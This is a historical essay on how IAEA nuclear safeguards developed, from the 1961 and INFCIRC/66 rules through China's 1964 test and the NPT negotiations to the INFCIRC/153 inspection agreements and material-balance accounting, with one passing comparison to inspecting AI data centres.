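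For many years, most of the agency's work came from taking over inspections that the United States and Britain had arranged with their customers. Once the IAEA seemed able to do these inspections, the United States decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements, except those with EURATOM. Every customer but Japan objected at first, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. According to a Swiss contributor to the same memoirs, even Switzerland had to be reminded that it had originally wanted international inspectors rather than inspectors from a single nuclear power.

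Gunnar Randers, who ran Norway's atomic energy institute and chaired the committee that revised the 1961 rules, had foreseen this reluctance. In 1958 he told Cole that control offered national laboratories "only the promise of inconvenience and unpleasantness", and he suggested combining it with services they wanted. Büchler admitted that the agency had made little progress in doing so. Governments accepted control because they still needed American fuel and many of their agreements were due for amendment.

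### The Soviet reversal of June 1963

In February 1963 the Board agreed without a dissenting vote to extend the rules to reactors of any size. India, which was buying large reactors from Canada and the United States, did not object. When the Board took up the revised text in June, the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, supported it and called for a general review of the system. He told his startled colleagues that the Soviet Union had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

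Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official who had helped negotiate the Statute, attributed the change mainly to the thaw between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The timing fits, and the same thaw led to a 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. But friendlier relations with the Americans would not by themselves have made Soviet leaders want more inspection of other countries.

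China and West Germany gave Soviet leaders better reasons for that. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, later wrote that his government had kept no nuclear secrets from China and had packed a prototype bomb for shipment before cancelling at the last moment. After the two countries fell out, the Soviet Union faced an enemy it had helped to arm. Regret over that help could have influenced the decision of 1963, but China's first test could not have, because it took place in October 1964.

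Roehrlich names both countries as sources of Soviet fear. She quotes the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, who said that around 1963 and 1964 his country became "more Catholic than the Pope" about safeguards. West Germany is the better explanation for this change, although IAEA inspectors could not enter West German plants in 1963 and nobody knew whether they ever would. The Soviet Union would have been strengthening the system in the hope that it would reach West Germany later. In 1966 two Soviet allies, Poland and Czechoslovakia, offered to put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards if West Germany would do the same, which supports this reading.

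### INFCIRC/66 and West Valley

With both superpowers in favour, the agency could replace the 1961 rules, which few people other than their drafters had understood. Another working group under Randers finished a simpler system within a year, and the Board approved it provisionally in February 1965 by 22 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. The agency extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) sets out the combined version, known as INFCIRC/66.

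In August and September 1967, ten inspectors tested the new procedures at West Valley in New York State, where a plant was reprocessing ten tonnes of used fuel from an American power reactor. This was the agency's first inspection of a reprocessing plant and the first time its inspectors stayed on site while a plant ran. Nuclear material is much harder to track in a reprocessing plant than in a reactor, because the fuel arrives as solid pieces that inspectors can count and then becomes a liquid they have to measure. At the end, less than 0.3 percent of the material that passed through the plant was unaccounted for.

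That was a good result for a first attempt. The same percentage would be more worrying in a bigger plant, because 0.3 percent of 2.7 tonnes of plutonium is about 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA later treated as enough for one bomb.

The system grew quickly after the Soviet change of policy. By mid-1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors. Six years later the number of states with approved agreements had risen to 32. Safeguards now extended to 78 reactors, ten of which produced power while the rest were for research, and to four other plants, including two that reprocessed fuel on a pilot scale. Between 1965 and 1970 the agency's annual safeguards budget more than tripled, from $354,000 to about $1.27 million.

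### What inspectors could not see

Suppose a country had two identical reactors, one imported under safeguards and one it had built itself. Inspectors could account for every fuel element in the first but would have no right to ask about the second. Such safeguards are called item-specific because they cover particular plants, equipment or shipments. They could show that the country had kept its promise about the imported reactor, but not whether it was building a bomb with plutonium from the other one. Safeguarded imports could even make a bomb easier to build, by freeing the country's own uranium for the uninspected reactor.

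In 1962 and 1963 Israel and South Africa jointly notified the IAEA of deliveries to Israel totalling ten tonnes of uranium oxide. Israel had promised to use the uranium only for peaceful purposes, but neither government placed it under safeguards, so the IAEA knew about the material but could not track it. As late as 1995, India, Israel and Pakistan still had only item-specific safeguards. All three are known or believed to have built nuclear weapons, using plants that their safeguards agreements did not cover.

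The inspectors' job did not include looking for hidden plants. Roehrlich notes that the Statute did not address secret weapons programmes, although the UN commission of the 1940s had clearly identified the risk. Inspectors also had access to only some of a country's nuclear plants, so they could not trace material through its whole nuclear industry, from fresh fuel to separated plutonium.

For the items they covered, item-specific safeguards were in some ways stricter than the NPT safeguards that followed. INFCIRC/66 covered plants and equipment as well as nuclear material, whereas NPT safeguards apply only to the material. States also promised not to use safeguarded items for any military purpose, which ruled out submarine fuel, a use the NPT permits.

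Safeguards barely worked for the first five years, which the agency spent writing rules, granting exemptions and practising on American reactors. They became workable after 1963, before the NPT made them compulsory. Inspectors gained regular entry to plants in dozens of countries, many of which had not wanted them, and showed at West Valley that they could keep accounts for a plant that separates plutonium. In 1970, when the agency's staff needed a first draft of the NPT safeguards agreement, they started from the text of INFCIRC/66.

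The system failed because it covered too little, and better inspectors could not have fixed that. It applied only to countries that depended on American, British or Canadian supplies, and only when the supplier insisted on safeguards, which it chose not to do with EURATOM. At the IAEA's 1966 conference, Norway proposed that every state without nuclear weapons should place its entire nuclear programme under safeguards.

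## China's 1964 test and the making of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT of 1968 did much of what Norway had proposed at the IAEA two years earlier. The main idea of the treaty was older than China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, and American officials had been expecting that test for years. So although the treaty came less than four years after the test, it is a weaker example of a shock producing reform than it first appears.

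### A uranium bomb at Lop Nur

China exploded the device at Lop Nur, a desert site in the west of the country. The yield was about 22 kilotons, somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb's. Mao Zedong, China's leader, had wanted a nuclear weapon since a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in 1955. "If we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing," he told senior party officials in April 1956 (quoted in Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, a collection of declassified documents).

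Chinese leaders sought and received considerable Soviet help, including support for research reactors, before the two governments fell out. The device China tested in 1964 was code-named 596 after June 1959, when Moscow refused to hand over a prototype bomb. Soviet technical help had ended by late 1960, but one State Department intelligence officer concluded that the Chinese already knew enough to build a weapon eventually without it.

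American analysts expected a plutonium bomb, because every earlier nuclear power had started with one. They had also seen photographs of what they took to be a plutonium-producing reactor at Baotou, in northern China. They knew that China was building an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but thought it too small to supply a test. Then Air Force aircraft collected debris from the explosion, and laboratory analysis showed that the fuel was highly enriched uranium. In November the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was still unsure where the uranium came from. DIA's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Nuclear Weapons* (1964) names Lanzhou as the most likely source, but notes that the plant probably had too few enrichment stages to produce it in the ordinary way. Lanzhou was the source. Inspectors inside the plant would have been less likely to misjudge what it could produce.

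The timing of China's test surprised some US officials. In August 1964, the intelligence agencies had satellite photographs of the test site and judged that a test would probably come after the end of the year. But on 29 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that one might be near. After the test, the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) called it "no surprise".

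### What governments had already proposed

A Western disarmament package of August 1957 contained the first proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, took up the idea at the UN in 1958 and kept raising it. According to a once-secret history of the talks by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2018), the United States was unenthusiastic at first. Its officials worried that an agreement might interfere with NATO's nuclear defences, or that the Soviet Union might evade it. They backed the Irish resolution of 1959 somewhat reluctantly and did not support the next one.

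In December 1961, nearly three years before China's test, the General Assembly unanimously approved a third Irish resolution. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them. Those commitments became the core of Articles I and II of the NPT.

Both superpowers voted for the resolution, but they disagreed about what "control" meant. The United States wanted to create a Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO countries would own and crew together. American officials argued that this would be compatible with the resolution as long as no ally could fire the missiles by itself. Soviet officials saw it as a way to bring West Germany closer to control of nuclear weapons. "Germany is the number one problem", the Soviet ambassador,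 Anatoly Dobrynin, told Rusk in August 1962.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. President John Kennedy hoped this would slow the spread of weapons, and warned that there might otherwise be as many as 25 nuclear powers. But he would not abandon the MLF to get a wider treaty. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) reports that in July he also told his negotiator to avoid any clause that would stop the United States from giving weapons to France.

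### The argument in Washington

Some American officials had wanted to stop China by force. At a White House meeting in June 1963, William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested that the Chinese could be handled with Soviet cooperation "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". A State Department study of April 1964 advised against an attack. It argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not justify the political damage and military risks, and that bombing might leave undiscovered plants intact.

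Foster's agency proposed a peaceful alternative in May 1964: a treaty that would forbid non-nuclear states to make weapons and put their peaceful programmes under IAEA safeguards. In August it warned that a Chinese test could lead to a world of ten nuclear powers, and later twenty. Senior officials were still trying to complete the MLF and were not ready to accept the agency's advice. Rusk had pointed out in June that the government had not decided whether to oppose other countries' getting the bomb once China had it.

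After the test President Lyndon Johnson asked for a "higher-level, harder look" at the problem and appointed a committee of ten under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. The historian Francis Gavin, whose work Miller draws on here, has identified four options that it considered:

1. Let nuclear weapons spread, or help them spread, to selected countries.
2. Keep the existing policy of opposing their spread where this was fairly cheap.
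3. Accept substantial costs and risks to prevent it.
4. Make it the first aim of American foreign policy, and try to reverse existing nuclear programmes.

The first option had serious support. Rusk told colleagues in November that he could imagine situations in which it might be desirable for Japan or India to have its own bomb. He later suggested that Asian allies might draw on an American stockpile. Gilpatric objected that exceptions would lead to more exceptions. An Indian bomb might lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian and an Israeli one, and a Japanese bomb might lead to German and Italian ones. When Rusk defended deciding case by case, Gilpatric asked how that could work "when each case has so much impact on others". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had been open to an Asian nuclear force but came round to Gilpatric's view in January.

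The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation reported on 21 January 1965 and chose the third option. Its members wrote that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". They wanted the widest possible treaty, a complete test ban, a larger IAEA, and economic penalties ready for any country that decided to build a bomb. They also urged the United States to rely less on nuclear weapons, because its example would influence other governments.

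They could not agree on the MLF. Several members thought something like it might be essential to keep West Germany from building its own bomb, while others thought consulting the Germans about nuclear planning would be enough. But the members did agree that work on a treaty should not wait for the MLF question to be settled.

Johnson did not publicly endorse the report. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that Rusk had "real doubts" about it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The White House kept the report secret and never formally issued the order drafted to carry it out. But in June, Johnson told Foster's agency to draw up a programme against the spread of nuclear weapons, and much of what followed resembled the committee's advice.

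### India and Japan

India had fought a border war with China in 1962 and now faced a nuclear-armed neighbour. Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, argued that the country should be able to produce a bomb within a few months to counter the psychological effect of China's, according to a document summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The government declined to build one but showed interest in a security guarantee from the nuclear powers.

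American officials considered how to keep India from changing its mind. A committee that reported two days before the test had weighed helping India build a bomb, threatening sanctions, offering inducements, or doing nothing. It recommended inducements, including a private assurance of support if China attacked. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted no specific military commitments, and Rusk doubted in 1966 that the Senate would accept new ones. Pressure in India rose again that year after China's third test. An American government paper, *The Indian Nuclear Weapons Problem*, describes Indian leaders as still "holding the line" but close to a decision.

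The Japanese debate was quieter, at least in public, because the bombings of 1945 had made nuclear weapons deeply unpopular. In December 1964 Prime Minister Satō Eisaku privately told the American ambassador that it was common sense to have such weapons if others had them, although the Japanese public was not ready. The following month Johnson reassured Satō that the United States would defend Japan. Unlike India, Japan had an alliance with the United States, which probably explains much of the difference in how worried American officials were about the two countries.

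### Drafting the treaty

Most of the bargaining took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen countries chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union. France refused to attend and China was not a member.

The United States presented a draft treaty in August 1965 that still allowed a future European nuclear force to act by majority vote if an existing nuclear power gave up its independent force to join. Britain said publicly that it had wanted to close this loophole. The Soviet draft of September banned any sharing of ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Nearly a year after the Chinese test, the superpowers were still divided over West Germany. Early in 1966, American and British diplomats spent days debating whether to define "control" as the power to "use" nuclear weapons or to "fire" them, because the British doubted that "fire" covered bombs dropped from aircraft.

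India and the decline of the MLF then helped to break the deadlock. The MLF's supporters had missed their target of signing it by the end of 1964, and European interest was weak. In June 1966 McNamara cited the pressure in India when he urged Rusk to reconsider the American position. NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a voice in planning but no share in owning the weapons. By the end of the year American and Soviet negotiators had tentatively agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons to any recipient, while allowing the United States to keep weapons in Europe under its own control.

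On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that left Article III blank, because they had not settled who would inspect Western Europe. They filled in the article in January 1968. Meanwhile, non-nuclear states asked for more in return for their promises, and amendments from Mexico helped turn general statements about peaceful technology and disarmament into treaty articles. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

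### What the articles require

Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons or to help other states make them. Article II forbids those other states to receive or make nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Both articles cover all nuclear explosives, including those meant for digging canals or harbours, because the same devices could destroy a city.

The safeguards in Article III cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". Source material includes natural uranium, and special fissionable material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Covering all such material closes the gap left by item-specific safeguards. The article also bars every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved is under safeguards.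 It leaves the inspection procedures to separate agreements with the IAEA.

Article IV protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises to share technology. Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost, but this never happened. Article VI requires the parties to negotiate on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. Sweden, India and the other non-aligned countries in Geneva had wanted the treaty tied to tangible steps, but they got only a promise of further negotiations.

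Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because of its 1964 test, although it had rejected the treaty and did not join until 1992. India, which tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons option. The cut-off kept the privileged group from growing, but it also gave formal recognition to China, whose test had caused so much alarm.

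### Cause or accelerant?

Miller makes the strongest case that the test caused the change in American policy. In the 1950s and early 1960s, he argues, officials thought they could let some friendly countries have nuclear weapons without setting off a wider race. An intelligence estimate of June 1963 predicted that a Chinese test probably would not lead India to start a weapons programme. After the test, officials feared that each new nuclear power would lead to others, so exceptions looked dangerous and a treaty covering every country made sense for the first time. China was also poor, so its success suggested that many other countries could build a bomb.

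Other scholars put more weight on motives that did not depend on the test. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers wanted to keep their influence over allies, after seeing France and China become more independent as they acquired nuclear weapons. Dane Swango sees the treaty mainly as a way to stop West Germany and India from acquiring nuclear weapons, hidden by an "egalitarian façade". Gavin, in *Blasts from the Past*, credits the Gilpatric Committee with helping to transform American policy and prepare the way for the treaty.

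These explanations overlap, and Miller accepts that there is evidence for the others. The dates suggest that the test hastened the treaty. Ireland had already supplied the basic bargain, and Foster's agency had recommended a treaty with safeguards five months before the explosion. Fear of China also predated the test. Rusk said in December 1963 that it accounted for 95 percent of the American interest in an agreement. After the test, however, American leaders slowly became willing to give up the MLF, a concession the Soviet Union had already been demanding, though the plan's poor prospects in Europe made it easier to abandon.

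The test's effect on inspection is harder to trace. The American draft of 1965 called on states only to help apply safeguards, because allies thought a binding rule would look discriminatory. The Soviet draft had no safeguards. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a compulsory rule, with support from Senator Pastore. McNamara, who had done much to win the argument for a treaty, also wanted stronger safeguards, but wrote in February 1966 that he would not let them stand in the way of an otherwise acceptable treaty.

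## West German and Japanese objections to inspection

West Germany and Japan, which had advanced nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, objected most to NPT inspections and expected to receive the most. The CIA intelligence memorandum *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971) predicted that more than half of all inspections would probably take place in countries like these. West German and Japanese companies competed with American, British and French ones, which the treaty exempted from inspection.

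### What West Germany and Japan feared

By February 1967 American and Soviet negotiators were moving towards a draft treaty, and the US embassy in Bonn thought "raging" was not too strong a word for the West German debate. Thomas Hughes, the State Department's head of intelligence, summarised the objections for Rusk in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967). He reported that some conservative members of parliament and scientists feared industrial espionage by IAEA inspectors from communist countries. Another member of parliament thought the Soviet Union would hinder German research by claiming that civil projects were a cover for weapons.

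Critics also expected German industry to fall behind because the nuclear powers could apply what they learned from weapons work to civil reactors, a benefit known as spin-off. Karl Wirtz, a reactor expert, told a cabinet committee that the lack of spin-off would not damage German research, and most ministers were reportedly relieved. But later that month Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the country's most prestigious scientists, told Christian Democratic members of parliament that the treaty would harm research and industry.

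Inspection would burden West German and Japanese companies but not their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the industrial countries therefore insisted that those states open their civil plants to inspection too.

France made the problem worse because it belonged to EURATOM, which already inspected civil plants in all six member countries, but did not intend to sign the NPT. The Germans argued that if IAEA inspection undermined EURATOM's, France might escape inspection altogether. An Italian official predicted that nuclear investment would then flow to France. A history of the negotiations, which the U.S. Department of State declassified in 2018, also describes a legal obstacle. EURATOM owned all the fissile material in civil use in its member countries, so the IAEA could hardly inspect it without an agreement with EURATOM. Soviet diplomats dismissed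 EURATOM's safeguards as "self-inspection".

Japan's complaint was more technical. In September 1967 the Soviet Union proposed a text that applied safeguards to nuclear plants as well as to the material in them. The Japanese ambassador in Geneva told the Americans that Japanese industry already disliked the IAEA's rules, and feared that this text would prevent those rules from being changed and let the Soviets demand inspection of every plant. He thought the treaty only needed to state that safeguards were meant to check the flow of material. Japan was also determined not to accept stricter terms than EURATOM's members got.

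### The dispute in Bonn

Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger's coalition of Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and Social Democrats was divided over the treaty. Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian party, wrote to Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would "fight against" it. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister and a Social Democrat, wanted to sign it once West Germany had certain assurances. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, an essay based on German archives, describes even the officials who came to favour signing as sceptics.

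Hughes did not think espionage or lost technology was at the heart of the opposition. In his judgement the strongest feelings were about status and trust. Many West Germans believed the treaty would make their country permanently inferior to Britain and France, and suspected that the Americans had made a deal with the Soviet Union behind their backs. Strauß called the treaty a "super-Yalta", after the 1945 conference at which the Allies planned the post-war order. A few weeks later Hughes was asking, in the title of another report, *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty?*

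In October 1967, according to the State Department's history, West Germany's science minister and the top official at its defence ministry reportedly advised Kiesinger to sink the treaty, using the argument that France would escape safeguards. Brandt persuaded him to take a more moderate line. Brandt then wrote to Rusk that his government had already given up its demand that safeguards apply to every country, but would not accept "double controls" by EURATOM and the IAEA.

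The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and Brandt urged Kiesinger to sign by early autumn. In August Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the dispute grew more bitter. Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany did not sign. The ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, answered that the treaty's failure would be good for the alliance. The government's disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, expected little harm from staying out. An official who prepared a separate assessment could not reconcile it with the ambassadors' views.

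Kiesinger put off the decision until after the election of September 1969. Brandt became chancellor, and his government signed on 28 November, attaching a declaration and a note that set out its conditions.

The espionage argument was therefore partly a respectable cover for other grievances. An exchange from April 1968 suggests how far politics outweighed any interest in inspection. East Germany had offered to accept IAEA safeguards if it could join the agency. West German diplomats told the Americans that they would rather have no IAEA inspections in East Germany than see it become a member, since membership would raise its international standing. The industrial objections still mattered because diplomats could address them by writing rules to protect trade secrets, though no inspection rule could give West Germany equal status with Britain.

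### Johnson's offer

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, but the Soviet Union did not. Brandt called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls".

The American offer to accept inspection of its power stations was meant to share the inconvenience, so that an American reactor company would have to deal with inspectors just as its German rival did. The United States was already known to be making bombs, so the inspections could not show whether it was. The offer took a long time to carry out. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*,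 the two sides signed the agreement in November 1977 and it took effect in December 1980.

The offer eased tensions but did not resolve the dispute. Four days after Johnson spoke, Grewe told NATO that his government still wanted assurances, including one that safeguards would apply only to material. The final text of Article III let countries negotiate with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", so EURATOM could negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty.

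### Was there any espionage?

Western officials responded to the espionage charge by saying that a country could refuse any particular inspector, and they denied that inspections made spying possible. Neither side seems to have had an actual example to cite. Hughes's memorandum contains no example of an inspector taking a secret, and IAEA inspectors had not yet worked in West German plants.

The CIA's 1971 memorandum doesn't mention any theft either, and concludes that inspections had generally gone smoothly. The closest thing to an incident is a Japanese complaint from late 1970 that IAEA staff seemed to be looking into matters unrelated to diversion. The complaint could equally refer to spying or to an inspector asking too many questions.

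The lack of a proven case of inspectors stealing commercial secrets is weak evidence that it never happened, because an engineer who memorises the layout of a machine takes nothing that would be missing from the material accounts. Companies could reasonably worry about a loss they might never detect, and AI developers asked to admit inspectors to their data centres would have the same worry.

### The Karlsruhe approach

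The technical answer came largely from the Nuclear Research Centre at Karlsruhe, in West Germany, where Wirtz and the physicist Wolf Häfele were among the leaders. They proposed that inspectors should follow the flow of nuclear material, using instruments at a limited number of "strategic points", instead of examining whole plants.

In a factory that turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel, for example, the company's secrets lie in how its machines work. Inspectors need to know whether all the plutonium that went in has come out or is still there. They can check this without studying the machines, by measuring the powder on arrival, the fuel and waste on departure, and the stock on hand, and by using seals and cameras to monitor the other ways out. Instruments could also do some of the work of resident inspectors, which would reduce both the cost and the opportunity for spying.

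This approach suited a treaty that covered all of a country's civil material, because inspectors could check one plant's recorded output against the next plant's recorded input. Between 1967 and 1969, experts working for the IAEA developed the idea of the material balance area, a zone for which all material entering, leaving and present is measured.

The approach depended on accurate measurement, which was hard when plutonium was in liquid or powder form. It also assumed that material moved only along the routes inspectors knew about. If a company brought undeclared uranium in through an unwatched door and took it out the same way, the measurements at the agreed points would still balance.

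In the NPT's preamble, the parties only expressed support for developing the principle of using instruments at strategic points. The industrial countries wanted the principle written into the inspection rules.

### The Safeguards Committee of 1970–71

On 6 April 1970, a month after the NPT took effect, the IAEA's Board set up a committee to work out what the safeguards agreements should contain. Forty-eight countries took part. Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist, chaired most of the meetings and did it well, although some NATO governments had doubted that someone from a communist country should have the job.

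The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted strong powers for inspectors. West Germany, Japan and the other industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted those powers limited and spelled out in detail. The committee finished in March 1971, after eight months. The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Its 116 paragraphs were negotiated, and many of them both give inspectors a power and limit it.

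**Material and equipment.** Paragraph 2 repeats the coverage set by Article III of the NPT. The EURATOM countries kept out the plants and equipment that INFCIRC/66 had covered. The IAEA later described the change as a shift from arrangements for particular facilities to a system covering the full fuel cycle. Uranium exporters won an exemption for mines and ore processing in paragraph 33, but paragraph 34 requires countries to report exports and imports of uranium even at that early stage.

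A country could still take material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT allows, such as submarine fuel. Paragraph 14 requires it to inform the agency and agree on arrangements first, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The committee accepted that enrichment and reprocessing are not military in themselves, so a country could not keep those plants outside safeguards by calling them part of a submarine programme.

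Under paragraph 76(c), inspectors on routine visits have access only to the agreed strategic points and the plant's records. This limit was the main concession the industrial countries won. Paragraph 116 softens the limit by defining strategic points as places that together provide all the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards, so in principle the agency could insist on as many points as it needed.

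Inspectors have wider access until the agency and the country agree on strategic points. During that period, paragraph 76(a) lets them visit any location where the country's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. Paragraph 73 also allows "special inspections" if the agency considers the country's information inadequate. Under paragraph 77, these can extend to other places only if the country agrees. If it refuses and the matter is urgent, the Board can demand action under paragraph 18.

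Japan and West Germany wanted more notice of inspections than the Americans did. Paragraph 83 requires at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice at others, while paragraph 84 permits some inspections without notice. The 1961 rules had required a week's notice for every routine inspection.

In return, the industrial countries got a limit on the amount of inspection. For a plant handling plutonium, paragraph 80 sets the yearly maximum at 30 × √*E* inspector-days, where *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The maximum is never less than 450 days. A plant with 900 kilograms could therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days a year, and a plant with four times as much plutonium could receive only twice as many. The maximum for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year.

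Paragraph 7 requires each country to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, which the agency then checks. Japan proposed that the agency should verify only that the country was carrying out its controls, and not check what the controls had found.

The proposal failed. Under paragraph 7 the agency verifies the findings of the national system, and its verification includes "independent measurements and observations". The United States and the Soviet Union had insisted on this, and Japan and the EURATOM countries accepted it. Independent measurement was the most important power the inspectors kept, because without it the system would have depended on the honesty of the government under inspection. The industrial countries won a smaller concession in the same paragraph, which requires the agency to consider how effective the national system is, so a country with good accounts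 could hope for fewer visits.

Several paragraphs address the fear of espionage. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and allows it to share what it learns only with the Board and with staff who need the information. Paragraph 8 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs, and lets a country show especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna. Paragraph 9 keeps a country's right to reject an inspector, much as in the 1961 rules.

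Paragraph 46(b)(iv) is the clearest application of the Karlsruhe idea. If part of a process is commercially sensitive, the country can ask for a special material balance area around it. Inspectors then measure the material that enters and leaves the area without examining the process inside.

The last dispute was about money, and according to the CIA it nearly undid the agreements on inspection. Developing countries, which had few nuclear plants to inspect, agreed to contribute only after the committee capped their share of the safeguards budget at 16.9 percent until 1975. Some of the advanced countries then felt they were paying too much for a system that mostly inspected them.

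### Separate bargains with EURATOM and Japan

INFCIRC/153 was a model agreement, and each country still had to conclude its own. The five EURATOM members without nuclear weapons (West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg) had said they would not ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what they would have to accept. Japan took the same position and would not finish its talks before the Europeans finished theirs. Kuentzel (2014) calls the safeguards negotiations a "marathon" in *Bonn und die Bombe*.

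France delayed the start, arguing that any IAEA role in EURATOM's safeguards would break the EURATOM treaty. The CIA believed that France's real aim was to free its civil plants from EURATOM inspection in exchange for its consent, as the Germans had feared in 1967.

When talks did begin, the EURATOM side proposed to apply the NPT's safeguards itself, with the IAEA making only spot checks. The IAEA refused, because the treaty gave EURATOM no such role. The two sides eventually agreed that each organisation would carry out its own safeguards, with a protocol to coordinate them and avoid duplicated work. West Germany therefore ended up with the double controls that Brandt had rejected, but EURATOM stayed in place and its inspectors would spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's.

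The parties signed the safeguards agreement on 5 April 1973. The five countries ratified the NPT together on 2 May 1975, and the agreement took effect on 21 February 1977. Negotiators did not settle the detailed arrangements for some important plants until March 1979.

Japan obtained nearly the same terms as EURATOM, on the condition that its national inspection system become as technically effective and as independent of plant operators as EURATOM's. Japanese officials took this as a promise of equality, and it opened the way for parliament to approve the NPT. Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 2 December 1977. IAEA negotiators maintained that both special arrangements rested on purely technical and organisational grounds, but they needed the arrangements to get the NPT ratified.

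### What the concessions bought

The concessions brought in West Germany and Japan, whose absence would have hurt the treaty most because they had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons. Hughes had predicted in 1967 that West Germany would sign whatever its objections, for the sake of its reputation and its relations with Eastern Europe. West Germany did sign, but signing did not let inspectors in. The industrial countries' leverage came from ratification, which they withheld until they had the terms they wanted.

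Accommodating these objections led to a routine inspection system built around material that governments had declared, at places they had agreed to show. The weakness of this system became obvious after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had been building undeclared nuclear plants. A contributor to the IAEA's collection of memoirs recalls the discovery as a shock.

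The German and Japanese negotiators were only partly to blame for the safeguards' weakness against undeclared plants. On 5 December 1967, before the committee existed, a deputy assistant secretary of state named Farley proposed replacing compulsory safeguards with a general appeal. He argued that they offered only "marginal additional assurance" because they covered declared plants and would not work against deliberate secret activity. Foster's arms control agency replied that safeguards would still reassure countries about their rivals, and that suspicion of rivals was a main reason for wanting a bomb. The Americans kept the safeguards, knowing about the gap. Freer movement inside declared plants would have made cheating there harder, but it would not have helped inspectors find undeclared ones.

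## How inspectors account for plutonium and uranium

Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors rely mainly on measurements of declared material taken at agreed points. In a store of fuel assemblies, they can check the items against the records. This is much harder at a reprocessing plant like the one at West Valley, because the fuel becomes a liquid. A large plant can also separate enough plutonium for more than two bombs a day, so small errors matter.

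### The material balance

Operators and inspectors divide each plant into material balance areas and track what enters, leaves and stays in each one. They measure the material where it is in a suitable form, at places the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls key measurement points. These include each area's entrances, exits and stores.

At the end of each period, usually a year, the operator works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

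MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The operator finds the closing stock by measuring it. If an area starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 520, it should hold 80. If the operator finds only 78.5, the MUF is 1.5 kilograms. A negative MUF is an apparent gain. "Shipments" here also covers other decreases, such as measured waste and radioactive decay. (Half of any plutonium-241 decays in a little over 14 years, so a store loses plutonium even if nobody touches it.)

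*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), published by Japan's Cabinet Office, gives a real example of a material balance. The country's reprocessing plants began 2025 with 3,784 kilograms of separated plutonium. Receipts and shipments were practically zero, while decay and transfers to and from waste removed about 0.6 kilograms. The plants ended the year with 3,781 kilograms and 3.2 kilograms of material unaccounted for (MUF), even though they separated no plutonium that year and staff did little more than store and sample the stock. Japan's plutonium fuel factory had an apparent gain of 0.5 kilograms. The Cabinet Office explains that such differences can come from measurement errors or from plutonium sticking to equipment.

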